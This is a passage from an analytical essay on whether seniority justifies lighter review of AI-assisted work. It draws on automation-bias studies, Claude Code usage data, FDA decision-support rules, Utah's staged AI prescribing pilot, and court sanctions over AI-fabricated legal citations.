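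According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Senior people often get the hardest work, so they may face this problem more than juniors do.

Some studies treat confidence as if it were expertise. Wolczynski and colleagues tested the two separately and found that how well people responded to an AI that sometimes withheld advice depended on how skilled they thought they were. Their actual accuracy before seeing advice made no detectable difference. In the pathology study, experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more. So a manager can't safely infer from a senior colleague's confidence that she has checked the AI's work. The colleague may be confident because the AI's answer matched hers, or because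 she has stopped considering its advice.

### Knowing the work and knowing the AI

Studies of "experience" measure either expertise in a field or experience with AI, and the two kinds of study reach different results. A person can have one without the other, as when an expert in payment systems knows very little about how AI systems fail.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured the AI background of 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked them to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After answering, most participants saw a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. With other factors held constant, the chance of changing an answer when the recommendation came from an AI was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for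 those with the most.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it more than those who know nothing, and people who know a lot become warier. The differences are modest, though, and few people were at the top of the scale, so the 16% is uncertain. Switching also wasn't necessarily a mistake, because some recommendations were correct. The participants were members of the public, so the study doesn't show whether a senior air-defence officer would do better. It does suggest that a short AI course could make some people trust AI more.

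The doctors in Pakistan had taken such a course, which lasted 20 hours. The training was not enough to stop bad advice from doing damage, but the trial can't show whether it helped or hurt because there was no untrained group.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at knowledge of the task instead. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each session and rated the user's expertise at that task. A senior engineer asking her first question about Rust, a programming language, would be rated a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python would be rated an expert if he can say exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow and can spot the case it gets wrong.

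Users rated as novices achieved a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. A session counted as a verified success if it appeared to achieve its goal and there was hard evidence for it, such as passing tests. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' ended in verified success. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

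People's occupations mattered much less. Among sessions that produced code, users in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for users in other jobs. The gain from novice to intermediate was also larger than the gain from intermediate to expert. This weighs against basing oversight on job titles. If these results carry over to undetected errors, people new to a particular task most need checking, and some of them will hold senior titles.

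These data have two limitations. Users were labeled experts partly for correcting Claude, so those who caught mistakes were more likely to get the label. Also, a bug that nobody noticed during the session would not have counted as a failure. The study is therefore better evidence about getting an agent to finish a job than about catching its hidden mistakes.

A separate Anthropic study, from February 2026, measured users' experience with Claude Code, which can ask users to approve each action or let them auto-approve everything. New users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. According to Blockchain News, people who have used the tool for about 750 sessions fully auto-approve more than 40%, and they also interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

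Experienced users' higher interruption rate might mean that they know when to step in, so they can stop approving every action and concentrate on what matters. It might also come entirely from a change of method, because a new user who is asked to approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt. The figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many bad actions they let through. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's own text reposted by The Greek Courier, acknowledges that some users may just have been setting up the product the way they liked it, since manual approval was the default.

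Turning approvals off may not reduce checking by much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says users approve 97% of the requests they see. Most of those requests are probably safe, but Anthropic takes the figure as a sign that approving can become a habit. Someone who has used an agent for hundreds of sessions watches fewer of its individual actions, so a second reviewer shouldn't assume that an experienced user has looked at each step.

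### Experts can lose their skills

Even a senior who is better than her colleagues at catching mistakes may lose that advantage. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied this in a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before AI became routine there and some after (The Decoder). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies (The Hospitalist). Zhou (2025) summarises the study for other specialists in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

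The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies done before AI was introduced and 22.4% of those done afterwards, a drop of about a fifth. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. An analysis that adjusted for patients' age and sex also linked exposure to AI with finding fewer adenomas.

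The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the centres over the same period, and it involved a single AI system. The doctors may also have lost concentration rather than skill, because they had got used to software that pointed out growths. Either way, patients whose doctor worked without the software got a less thorough examination than they would have before.

The study had no group of junior doctors, so it can't show whether juniors or seniors lose more skill. Juniors who train with AI from the start may never acquire the skill. But the result weakens one argument for exempting seniors, that they learned the work before AI existed and can therefore tell when AI is wrong. A senior's track record from before the team adopted AI may overstate what they can catch now. This also affects q, the chance that a reviewer catches an error, because reviewers are usually seniors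 whose own practice has changed in the same way.

*The oversight paradox* argues that this loss of skill is inherent in human oversight, because overseers get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge as the AI system improves. It recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots have to fly without autopilot. The colonoscopy study makes this seem sensible, although it didn't test whether practice would prevent the decline. For a software team, this might mean having senior engineers write some payment code by hand.

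### How low is a senior's error rate?

The mammography experiment gives both m and r for each group, which is enough to calculate p for any value of e. If the AI suggested the wrong category in 5% of cases, inexperienced radiologists would get 23.3% of ratings wrong and very experienced ones 19.5%. If it were wrong in 30% of cases, as it was in the main part of the experiment, they would get 38.3% and 28.7% wrong. Whatever the value of e, inexperienced radiologists would err at most about 1.5 times as often as very experienced ones. The calculation assumes that m and r stay the same as the AI improves, which is doubtful because people would probably trust a more accurate system more.

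Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment found a gap of about two to one between beginners and advanced programmers, so the twofold difference in the worked example looks reasonable, though it may slightly overstate the seniors' advantage.

The difference could be larger if experts also get better output from the AI, which would lower their e. Anthropic's coding data suggest that they might. Novices' sessions fell short of even partial success 23% of the time, compared with 8% to 9% for intermediate users and above, a ratio of about 2.7. If hidden errors followed the same pattern, and experts were also twice as good at catching them, juniors would make about five times as many errors as experts. That estimate is likely too high, because the two advantages probably overlap, but it is still far below the factor of 25 that the junior rule needed to come out ahead in the worked example.

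Even a large advantage over juniors wouldn't make a senior's p low enough to ignore. Suppose that a review costs $50 and catches half of the errors, that juniors let through 80% of the AI's serious mistakes, and that seniors let through 50%. These two rates are close to those in the mammography experiment. Leaving aside mistakes that people add themselves, this is how often the AI has to be seriously wrong for a review to pay for itself:

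| Operator | Error would cost $1,000 | Error would cost $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 12.5% of changes | 0.125% of changes |
| Senior | 20% of changes | 0.2% of changes |

The rate of serious AI errors at which review becomes worthwhile varies by a factor of 1.6 with the operator's seniority and by a factor of 100 with the stakes. A senior's high-stakes change is worth reviewing unless the AI gets fewer than one change in 500 seriously wrong.

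The senior row also applies only to work the person knows well. The senior engineer who is new to Rust belongs in the junior row when she writes Rust. If her $100,000 change is her first in the language, someone who has used it longer should review it.

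## What does medicine's trust in credentials show?

A doctor, like a senior engineer who is new to Rust, can be excellent at most of the job and a beginner at one part of it. Medicine has spent much longer than the software industry working out when to let people work alone, and researchers can compare its rules with what happened to patients.

Medicine decides who needs supervision mainly by credentials. In the United States, most medical graduates spend at least three years as residents, treating patients under supervision while they train in a specialty. Their supervisors gradually give them more independence. A doctor who finishes the training and holds a full licence can make most everyday diagnoses and write most prescriptions without anyone else's approval. Hospitals can restrict which procedures a doctor performs on their premises, but the licence covers the whole of medicine.

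### Trusting trainees with one task at a time

A newer approach splits the job into "entrustable professional activities", tasks that a supervisor can trust a trainee to do alone once the trainee has shown competence. *Approaching Training-Practice Gaps After the Transition* explains that trainees take on responsibility for each activity as they become ready for it. Supervision of each activity also decreases in steps, so a trainee may need close supervision for one task and very little for another.

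Suppose a first-year doctor has to assess a patient who has had a fall. *Bridging the gap* describes how supervisors handle assessments like this. At first, the supervisor and the trainee see the patient and decide on tests and treatment together, which some specialists called a "short leash". Later, the trainee sees the patient alone, but only after the supervisor has suggested what to ask and look for.

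*Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* includes the later steps in the five-level scale it gives as the most common. The supervisor stops giving instructions beforehand but stays close enough to help quickly if the trainee asks. Then the supervisor moves further away, or looks at the work only after the trainee finishes. At the highest level, the trainee supervises more junior colleagues doing the same task.

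First-year doctors can't work through the whole scale, because the rules require all of them to be supervised. This requirement sets oversight by person, since it applies equally to the best and worst first-year doctors. But how closely the supervisor watches depends on the task and on how well the trainee has done it before.

Some training programmes specify how much of a trainee's work the supervisor checks. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities* describes one for radiation technologists in Taiwan. When a trainee works at a distance, the supervisor checks every item at first, later only the key items, and finally the key items only if necessary. A software team could do something similar with its new engineer's payment changes. The reviewer would read every line for the first month, and after that only the lines that decide whether to charge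 the card.

The written description of an activity can also cover stakes. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* gives an eight-part description for occupational therapists. One part lists the potential risks if the trainee fails, so the writer has to consider harm before a supervisor decides how much to trust anyone. Another part is an expiration date. Ordinary seniority has no expiration date, but the Polish colonoscopy study suggests that experienced doctors could use one, since their unaided performance fell after AI became routine.

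Assessing trainees by task reveals differences that a certificate hides. *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* reports how many graduating residents in paediatrics had reached the level at which they could practise each activity unsupervised:

| Activity | Graduating residents ready to practise unsupervised |
|---|---|
| Newborn care | 98% |
| Common acute illnesses | 93% |
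| Resuscitating and stabilising a patient | 77% |
| Practice management | 63% |
| Behavioural and mental health | 53% |

If a doctor has finished residency, a clinic can be almost sure that she is ready to care for newborns, but her certificate is little better than a coin toss for judging whether she is ready to care for a child with depression. These figures come from supervisors' judgements rather than counts of errors, so some of the gaps may reflect stricter standards for some activities. Even so, the supervisors thought that many of these residents still needed supervision in tasks they would soon be free to do alone.

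### Do more experienced doctors get better results?

Hospitals have little reason to check their longest-serving doctors least, because doctors don't reliably become safer with experience. In 2005, Niteesh Choudhry, Robert Fletcher and Stephen Soumerai reviewed 62 comparisons of doctors' performance with their age or years in practice. In 32 of them, more experienced doctors did worse on everything the researchers measured. In another 13, they did worse on some measures and no differently on others. Performance improved with experience on every measure in only one comparison.

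Most of these comparisons measured what doctors knew or whether they followed recommended practice, and few measured patients' health. A doctor who departs from a guideline may have a good reason. One explanation that Choudhry and colleagues considered is that older doctors may still use treatments that were standard when they learned them. Those doctors would do worse on these measures because the correct answer has changed, even if they are as skilled as before.

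Yusuke Tsugawa and colleagues compared patients' death rates by their doctor's age in a 2017 study of more than 700,000 hospital admissions of Americans aged 65 or over. The doctors were hospitalists, who specialise in hospital care and usually treat whoever arrives during their shift, which makes it less likely that older doctors had sicker patients. After adjusting for differences between patients and between hospitals, the researchers found that 10.8% of patients died within 30 days if their doctor was under 40, compared with 11.1% for doctors in their forties, 11.3% for those in their fifties and 12.1% for those aged 60 or over.

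The youngest and oldest groups differ by 1.3 percentage points, or about one extra death for every 77 patients. Most patients who die in hospital would have died under any doctor, so this gap could reflect a much larger difference in serious errors. The study didn't count errors, so it can't show how much larger.

However, among doctors who treated many patients, age had no detectable relationship with patient mortality. Regular practice may keep older doctors' skills up to date, or doctors whose skills are declining may choose to see fewer patients. *Can a doctor be too old to practice medicine?* also raises the possibility that ageing makes it harder to take in new information and learn new methods.

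Later research on surgeons found a similar pattern. *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality* combined the results of earlier studies and found that older surgeons' patients died at 1.14 times the rate of middle-aged surgeons' patients (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.28). For young surgeons, the ratio was 1.02. Major complications did not differ clearly with age. The ratio of 1.14 is only a rough estimate, because the individual studies disagreed a lot about older surgeons and a direct comparison of old and young surgeons was inconclusive. Surgeons also have more say than hospitalists over which patients they treat.

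This research doesn't justify leaving trainees unsupervised, because it compares only qualified doctors, who had already passed through the years when a beginner learns the most. Error rates plausibly fall steeply during training, level off, and later rise for people who stop doing much of the work. This pattern would fit Anthropic's coding data, in which the step from novice to intermediate mattered more than the step from intermediate to expert.

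If the head of the shop's team now spends most of her time managing people, she resembles the older doctor with few patients. A rule exempting the longest-serving people from review would have exempted the group of hospitalists whose patients died most often.

### When a doctor's licence replaces a regulator's check

US law trusts medical credentials in another way, by letting some software go without the regulator's oversight if a health professional will be using it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the law has exempted some "clinical decision support" software, which gives advice about a patient's care. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) locates the exemption in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software has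 to meet four criteria to qualify:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support a health professional, or give one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
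4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on them.

The first criterion excludes AI systems that read mammograms from the exemption, however expert the radiologist. The last two make the exemption depend on the user. A program that suggests blood pressure drugs and shows its reasoning may be exempt if it is offered to doctors, but is not if it is offered to patients. The doctor is expected to catch the program's mistakes, so the FDA doesn't need to look for them first.

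This rule depends on credentials, not seniority. A newly licensed doctor and a department head both count as health professionals, and neither has to show skill at catching software's mistakes. The criteria also don't include how much harm a wrong recommendation could do, so advice about a dangerous cancer drug can qualify as easily as advice about a mild rash.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA limited the exemption by reading criterion 3 strictly. According to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, the agency considered how automated the software was, including the risk of automation bias, and whether the decision was time-critical. Software for urgent decisions automatically failed the criterion, so an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, counted as a device. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* says the FDA sees automation bias as a bigger risk when professionals don't have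 enough time to consider other information. The finding that pathologists relied more on AI under a ten-second countdown is some evidence for this.

The FDA was still defending that reading in January 2025, when it rejected a petition against the guidance, according to an article in the National Law Review. On January 6, 2026, the agency issued a revised version that dropped much of it. It did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size.

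Urgency alone no longer rules out the exemption. The FDA now considers it under criterion 4, along with the level of automation, when deciding whether a professional can really review the basis of the advice. However, another National Law Review article points out that at least one passage in the guidance still indicates that software for time-critical decisions fails criterion 3, perhaps because the FDA forgot to remove it.

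The revision also relaxed the treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022, the FDA expected exempt software to offer the professional multiple options. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that offers only one, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review article notes that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. A program that wrongly left out a good alternative would look much the same to a busy doctor as one that correctly found only one option.

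Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. JD Supra's article says the FDA has expanded the ways professionals can use software without it counting as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says there has been no fundamental deregulatory shift, because many existing policies remain. How much changes in practice will probably depend on how strictly the FDA applies criterion 4 to urgent decisions.

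Criterion 4 is the weak part of the exemption because it requires only that professionals be able to check the advice, whether or not they do. Doctors in the experiments described earlier often followed wrong advice. A better test would be to give doctors the software with planted errors and count how many they catch. If they missed half, their licences would be a poor substitute for FDA review.

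The FDA regulates software that doesn't qualify for the exemption mainly according to the harm it could cause. It puts devices into three classes. Class I covers low-risk products such as elastic bandages, and class II covers moderate-risk products such as powered wheelchairs. Class III includes devices that keep people alive or could cause serious injury, such as pacemakers, and manufacturers usually have to provide clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling them. A new type of device starts in class III unless the FDA decides a lower class is enough. The IEC standard for medical software has a similar default.

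A pacemaker stays in class III however skilled the cardiologist who implants it. But the FDA doesn't have to classify decision-support software that meets the four criteria, because the person-based rule applies first. That rule can therefore remove high-stakes software from the stakes-based system.

### Utah's prescribing AI started with acne cream

A pilot programme in Utah reverses this order. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI system to issue new prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), a patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles with a phone, and within about 15 minutes the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

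The state first restricted what the system could do. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe any oral drug, including isotretinoin, an acne treatment that can cause severe birth defects. The system must also turn away or refer to a doctor anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or whose acne is severe. The office says that "the evidence we require rises with the risk," and that it is less willing to test an AI system when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

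Within those limits, oversight decreases in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week |
| 3 | After that | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect |

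The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the system must have 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, no missed conditions that should have stopped it from prescribing, and the state's written approval. If something goes badly wrong later, Nolla must report it within 24 hours and return to having a physician review every prescription.

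The stages resemble a trainee doctor's progress from direct supervision to review after the fact, except that advancement depends on a measured record instead of a supervisor's impression. The system can also lose its independence within a day, which rarely happens to a senior doctor.

The record is short, however. An AI system that seriously harmed one patient in fifty would still have about a 13% chance of getting through its first 100 patients without harming any of them. Even 500 patients without a serious adverse event would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.6%. That would be weak evidence for letting an AI system prescribe isotretinoin. Letting it prescribe skin creams is more reasonable, because serious reactions to them are uncommon and a patient with irritated skin can stop using the cream. Much of the protection for patients therefore comes from limiting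 which drugs the system can prescribe while it builds its record.

They don't cover every kind of harm. A harmless cream could still be the wrong treatment if the patient has something other than acne, and a dermatologist who saw the patient in person might notice a suspicious mole that the AI system had no instructions to look for. Patients can message a physician at any time, but they would need a reason to think something was wrong.

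The 95% agreement target is also less informative than it looks. The physicians in the first stage decide whether to approve a prescription the AI has already written. If they tend to go along with it, agreement will be high even when some prescriptions are wrong, so the system's track record will partly reflect the reviewers' overreliance. Nolla could avoid this by having physicians write their own prescriptions for some patients before seeing the AI's. It would also help to compare the AI's agreement rate with how often two physicians agree with each other. Utah has made this comparison in an earlier pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In a presentation of early data, the state reported that clinicians agreed with the AI's recommendations as often as with one another's.

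The monthly samples in the third stage can miss a decline in quality. Suppose the system writes 500 prescriptions a month and an update makes 2% of them wrong. A physician would read 50 and find one bad prescription on average, but would have about a 36% chance of finding none. Reviewing every side effect should catch some of the errors the sample misses. The state could require a larger sample after each update, but reviewing everything would be expensive for a service that starts at $4.99 a month. At $100 an hour, the rate used in the earlier examples, $4.99 would pay for three minutes of a physician's time.

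Credentials still have a role in the pilot. Every prescription goes out under the licence of a physician who oversees the system, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm. This gives patients somebody to hold responsible. But by the third stage, no physician will have read most of the prescriptions, so a physician's name on one will no longer be evidence that a doctor thought it was right.

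Utah's medical licensing board has objected to this way of loosening oversight. On April 20, 2026, it sent a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot continued, but the state has since changed the agreement.

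Originally, Doctronic's system could qualify to send renewals straight to pharmacists after 250 prescriptions in total, whatever they were for. Renewing mostly routine drugs could therefore have qualified it to send renewals straight to pharmacists for drugs it had hardly ever handled. Now it has to complete 250 prescriptions within each group of medications before it can do so for that group. The state has also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can itself cause dangerous ones.

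## Does seniority protect lawyers from AI errors?

By the third stage of the Utah pilot, prescriptions go out under the licence of a physician who has not read most of them. American lawyers aren't supposed to treat court filings that way, because a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for what it says. Many have nonetheless signed filings that cite "hallucinations", cases that an AI system made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the first famous example, from 2023, in which a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. Since then, partners at large firms have had to apologise for the same mistake.

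### Supervising others and signing for yourself

Lawyers have a duty to supervise the people who work under them. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the states have adopted in varying forms. Under Rule 5.1, partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's lawyers follow the professional rules, and anyone who directly supervises another lawyer has a similar duty. Rule 5.3 sets similar duties for supervising paralegals, interns and other staff who aren't lawyers.

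In July 2024, the ABA applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, the opinion says that managers "must establish clear policies" on the use of AI, and that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. That ties checking to the work rather than the lawyer's rank.

The rules that require partners to supervise associates don't require associates to check the partners' work. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure partly fills this gap by making the lawyer who signs a filing certify, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The Supreme Court has described this responsibility as personal and impossible to delegate, so a first-year associate who signs a brief has the same duty as the head of the firm. Under Model Rule 5.2, junior lawyers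 must also follow the professional rules even when acting on a supervisor's instructions.

If a partner adds a paragraph to a brief that an associate signs, the associate is that paragraph's second reviewer. This only works if associates are willing to check what partners give them.

### A partner's fake citations

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the junior lawyer did not check. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner in Alabama, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prison system. In May 2025, Dunn's lawyers at the firm Butler Snow filed two motions that contained five false citations between them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025), by Judge Anna Manasco, describes what each lawyer did:

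| Lawyer | Rank | Part in the motions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Cranford | Of counsel (neither partner nor associate) | Drafted, signed and filed both | Sanctioned |
| Matthew Reeves | Partner, assistant practice group leader | Added the citations from ChatGPT | Sanctioned |
| William Lunsford | Partner, practice group leader | Skimmed one and did not read the other | Sanctioned |
| An associate | Associate | Received copies of the drafts by email | Released |
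| Another lawyer at the firm | Not stated | None; Cranford put her name on one by mistake | Released |

Cranford sent his drafts to his supervisors, Reeves and Lunsford. Reeves wanted more support for two points of law, so he asked ChatGPT for cases and added the results without looking any of them up. He returned his changes to the second motion at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning. Cranford read the changes for grammar and typing errors, then filed the motions. He told the court that he didn't usually check citations that came from Reeves or Lunsford.

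Lunsford approved the second motion about fifteen minutes after receiving it. He looked mainly at the facts and headings because Reeves had already reviewed the draft. He also told the court that he would not have expected Cranford to check legal authorities added by a more senior lawyer. All three lawyers handled the motion, and none of them looked up its false citation. The opposing lawyers found the problem.

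Butler Snow had a policy that should have prevented this. Since June 2023, it had required lawyers to get written permission from their practice group leader before using tools like ChatGPT for research, and to check the results in full by traditional methods. Reeves admitted that he knew about the policy and broke it. Lunsford said he had never received a request for permission.

Practice group leaders didn't need permission to use ChatGPT for research, so that part of the policy depended on the user's position. The exemption didn't cover Reeves, an assistant leader, so it didn't cause the false citations. But Lunsford, a practice group leader, could have used ChatGPT for the same research without telling anyone.

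Lunsford also said that in more than a decade of working with Reeves, he had never known him to add a citation without checking it. Manasco gave this little weight because Lunsford had not described any process that would have alerted him if Reeves had done so.

Butler Snow then hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, and 28 of its lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings on which any of the five lawyers had appeared since April 2023. They found no other fabricated cases. Lunsford's good opinion of his team's past work was apparently correct, but he could not tell from it whether Reeves had checked these particular citations.

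### How the judge treated the supervising partner

Manasco publicly reprimanded Cranford, Reeves and Lunsford, removed them from the case, and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She also ordered them to give copies of her decision to every lawyer at their firm, and to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases. She released the firm without a sanction because it had made reasonable efforts to prevent the misconduct.

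Rule 11 didn't apply, because it excludes motions about discovery, the stage at which the two sides exchange evidence. Manasco called this exclusion an apparently unintended anomaly and used the court's inherent power to punish misconduct instead. To use that power, she had to find that each lawyer's conduct amounted to bad faith, a harder test than Rule 11's.

Lunsford had not used AI or filed the motions, and he didn't know that Reeves had used ChatGPT, but he received the same sanctions. Manasco judged him more harshly because of his seniority, finding his indifference especially serious in a partner, supervisor and practice group leader. About three hours after the court ordered the lawyers to explain themselves, Lunsford had made things worse by asking to miss the hearing.

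Other courts have been less severe with lawyers who did little of the drafting. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated citations, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

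### Knowing the law doesn't reveal a fake case

Butler Snow pointed out that the legal arguments in its motions were correct. When the lawyers filed new versions, they found real cases to support the same points. Manasco refused to reduce the sanctions on that ground, partly because doing so would encourage careless use of AI by lawyers "who are already confident in their legal conclusion".

Experienced lawyers are the most likely to have that confidence, and they will often be right. Reeves's knowledge of the law could have helped him notice if ChatGPT had misstated a rule, but he could only have found out that a plausible case supporting a correct rule didn't exist by looking it up. A first-year associate with access to a legal database could have done that just as well.

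Expertise matters more for other mistakes. Hicks notes that AI errors in legal work range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. For example, a brief might cite a real case accurately but use it in an argument that undermines the client's position later in the trial. A senior lawyer would be more likely to notice this, but the experiments on doctors give little reason to expect her to notice every time.

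### What would a check have cost?

Neither motion looked important. Both sides agreed that Dunn's lawyers could question Johnson under oath, and the first motion was about when. A rule that ranked filings by how much the client could lose would probably have put that motion near the bottom and might not have required a second review. Most of the harm came from the false citations themselves, which wasted the time of the court and the other side and led to three lawyers being removed from the case.

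Morgan Lewis's review makes it possible to estimate what checking would have cost. The filings contained about seven citations each. If looking up a citation takes three minutes and a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, checking an average filing costs about $110. The two bad motions amount to about 0.6% of the team's filings, so p is 0.006. The reviewer's catch rate, q, should be close to 1, since searching for a nonexistent case will nearly always expose the problem. With these figures, checking every filing is worthwhile if a filing with fake citations causes a loss of more than about $18,000.

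The loss in *Johnson v. Dunn* was almost certainly larger. At the same rates, it would have cost $36,000 for Morgan Lewis's lawyers just to look up the citations they reviewed. That excludes Butler Snow's own investigation and the damage to its lawyers' careers. Checking the citations would have been worthwhile even for a team with a very good record, and even for a minor motion.

Most of the earlier cases Manasco listed led to much smaller fines, between $500 and $5,000. A 0.6% chance of a $5,000 fine costs a firm $30 on average, so a firm that cared only about fines would save money by not checking. This supports her argument that courts needed stronger sanctions to make unverified use of AI unprofitable.

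Butler Snow told the court that it would start checking every citation in its court documents before filing them. It also said it needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify anything they sign, even if a senior lawyer sent it to them. The citation check applies regardless of the lawyer's rank or the motion's importance, which is sensible because it takes about twenty minutes.

### Two judges withdraw their orders

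Two federal judges had to withdraw rulings in the same summer because of errors in orders on which junior staff had used AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists the errors, including misquoted state law, references to people who weren't in the case, and made-up quotations attributed to defendants. The judges explained what had happened in letters to the office that administers the federal courts and asked it to forward them to the committee's chairman, Senator Chuck Grassley.

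In New Jersey, a law school intern working for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for legal research on a securities case. Neals (2025) writes that this broke the rules of his chambers and the intern's law school. The court issued the opinion on June 30, 2025, and the defence pointed out apparent mistakes in it in a letter on July 22. In Mississippi, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order. Wingate (2025) says the court issued the order on July 20 and replaced it three days later.

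Both judges already required every draft to go through several levels of review, including a citation check. According to both letters, an early draft went out before that review took place. Tiering by person would have singled out the intern and the clerk for extra checking, but another review would not have helped if the drafts could still skip it.

The judges, the most senior people in their offices, did not stop the drafts either. Both signed the rulings, according to The Washington Times (2025). Neither letter says whether the judge read the draft closely before the court issued it. Bloomberg Government's *Judges Admit to AI Use After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) says the episode raised questions about how much the judges scrutinise documents issued under their names.

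Neals has since put his ban on AI research and drafting in writing, and says he has strengthened his review process. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. His staff also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the copies to the final draft. They can't print a case that doesn't exist, so a missing copy would be a sign of a problem even if he didn't recognise the citation as fake. This seems better than asking the judge to be more careful, because he can see whether his staff have done the check.

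### When a large firm's review fails

Errors can get through even when a review takes place. On April 18, 2026, the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised in a letter to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion containing AI hallucinations. The letter came from Andrew Dietderich, the founder and co-head of the firm's restructuring group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). The motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that didn't exist (Legal Cheek, 2026).

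The firm had policies on AI, but Dietderich said they were "not followed", according to The Star's *AI 'hallucinations' created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm's standard review process also missed the errors before the firm filed the motion. A reviewer who reads a motion for its argument may never open the cases it cites, as Lunsford's fifteen-minute review showed.

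The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the mistakes. Opposing lawyers also flagged problems in *Johnson v. Dunn* and in both judges' orders. They make unusually good reviewers because they have no reason to defer to the author's rank and can gain from finding an error. But they check a document only once it is before the court, and sometimes after the judge has acted on it. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) explains that Sullivan & Cromwell's motion asked for relief *ex parte*, meaning without the court first hearing from the other side. Firms need to check such requests carefully themselves, because opposing lawyers may see them too late.

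### Who appears in the database of AI errors?

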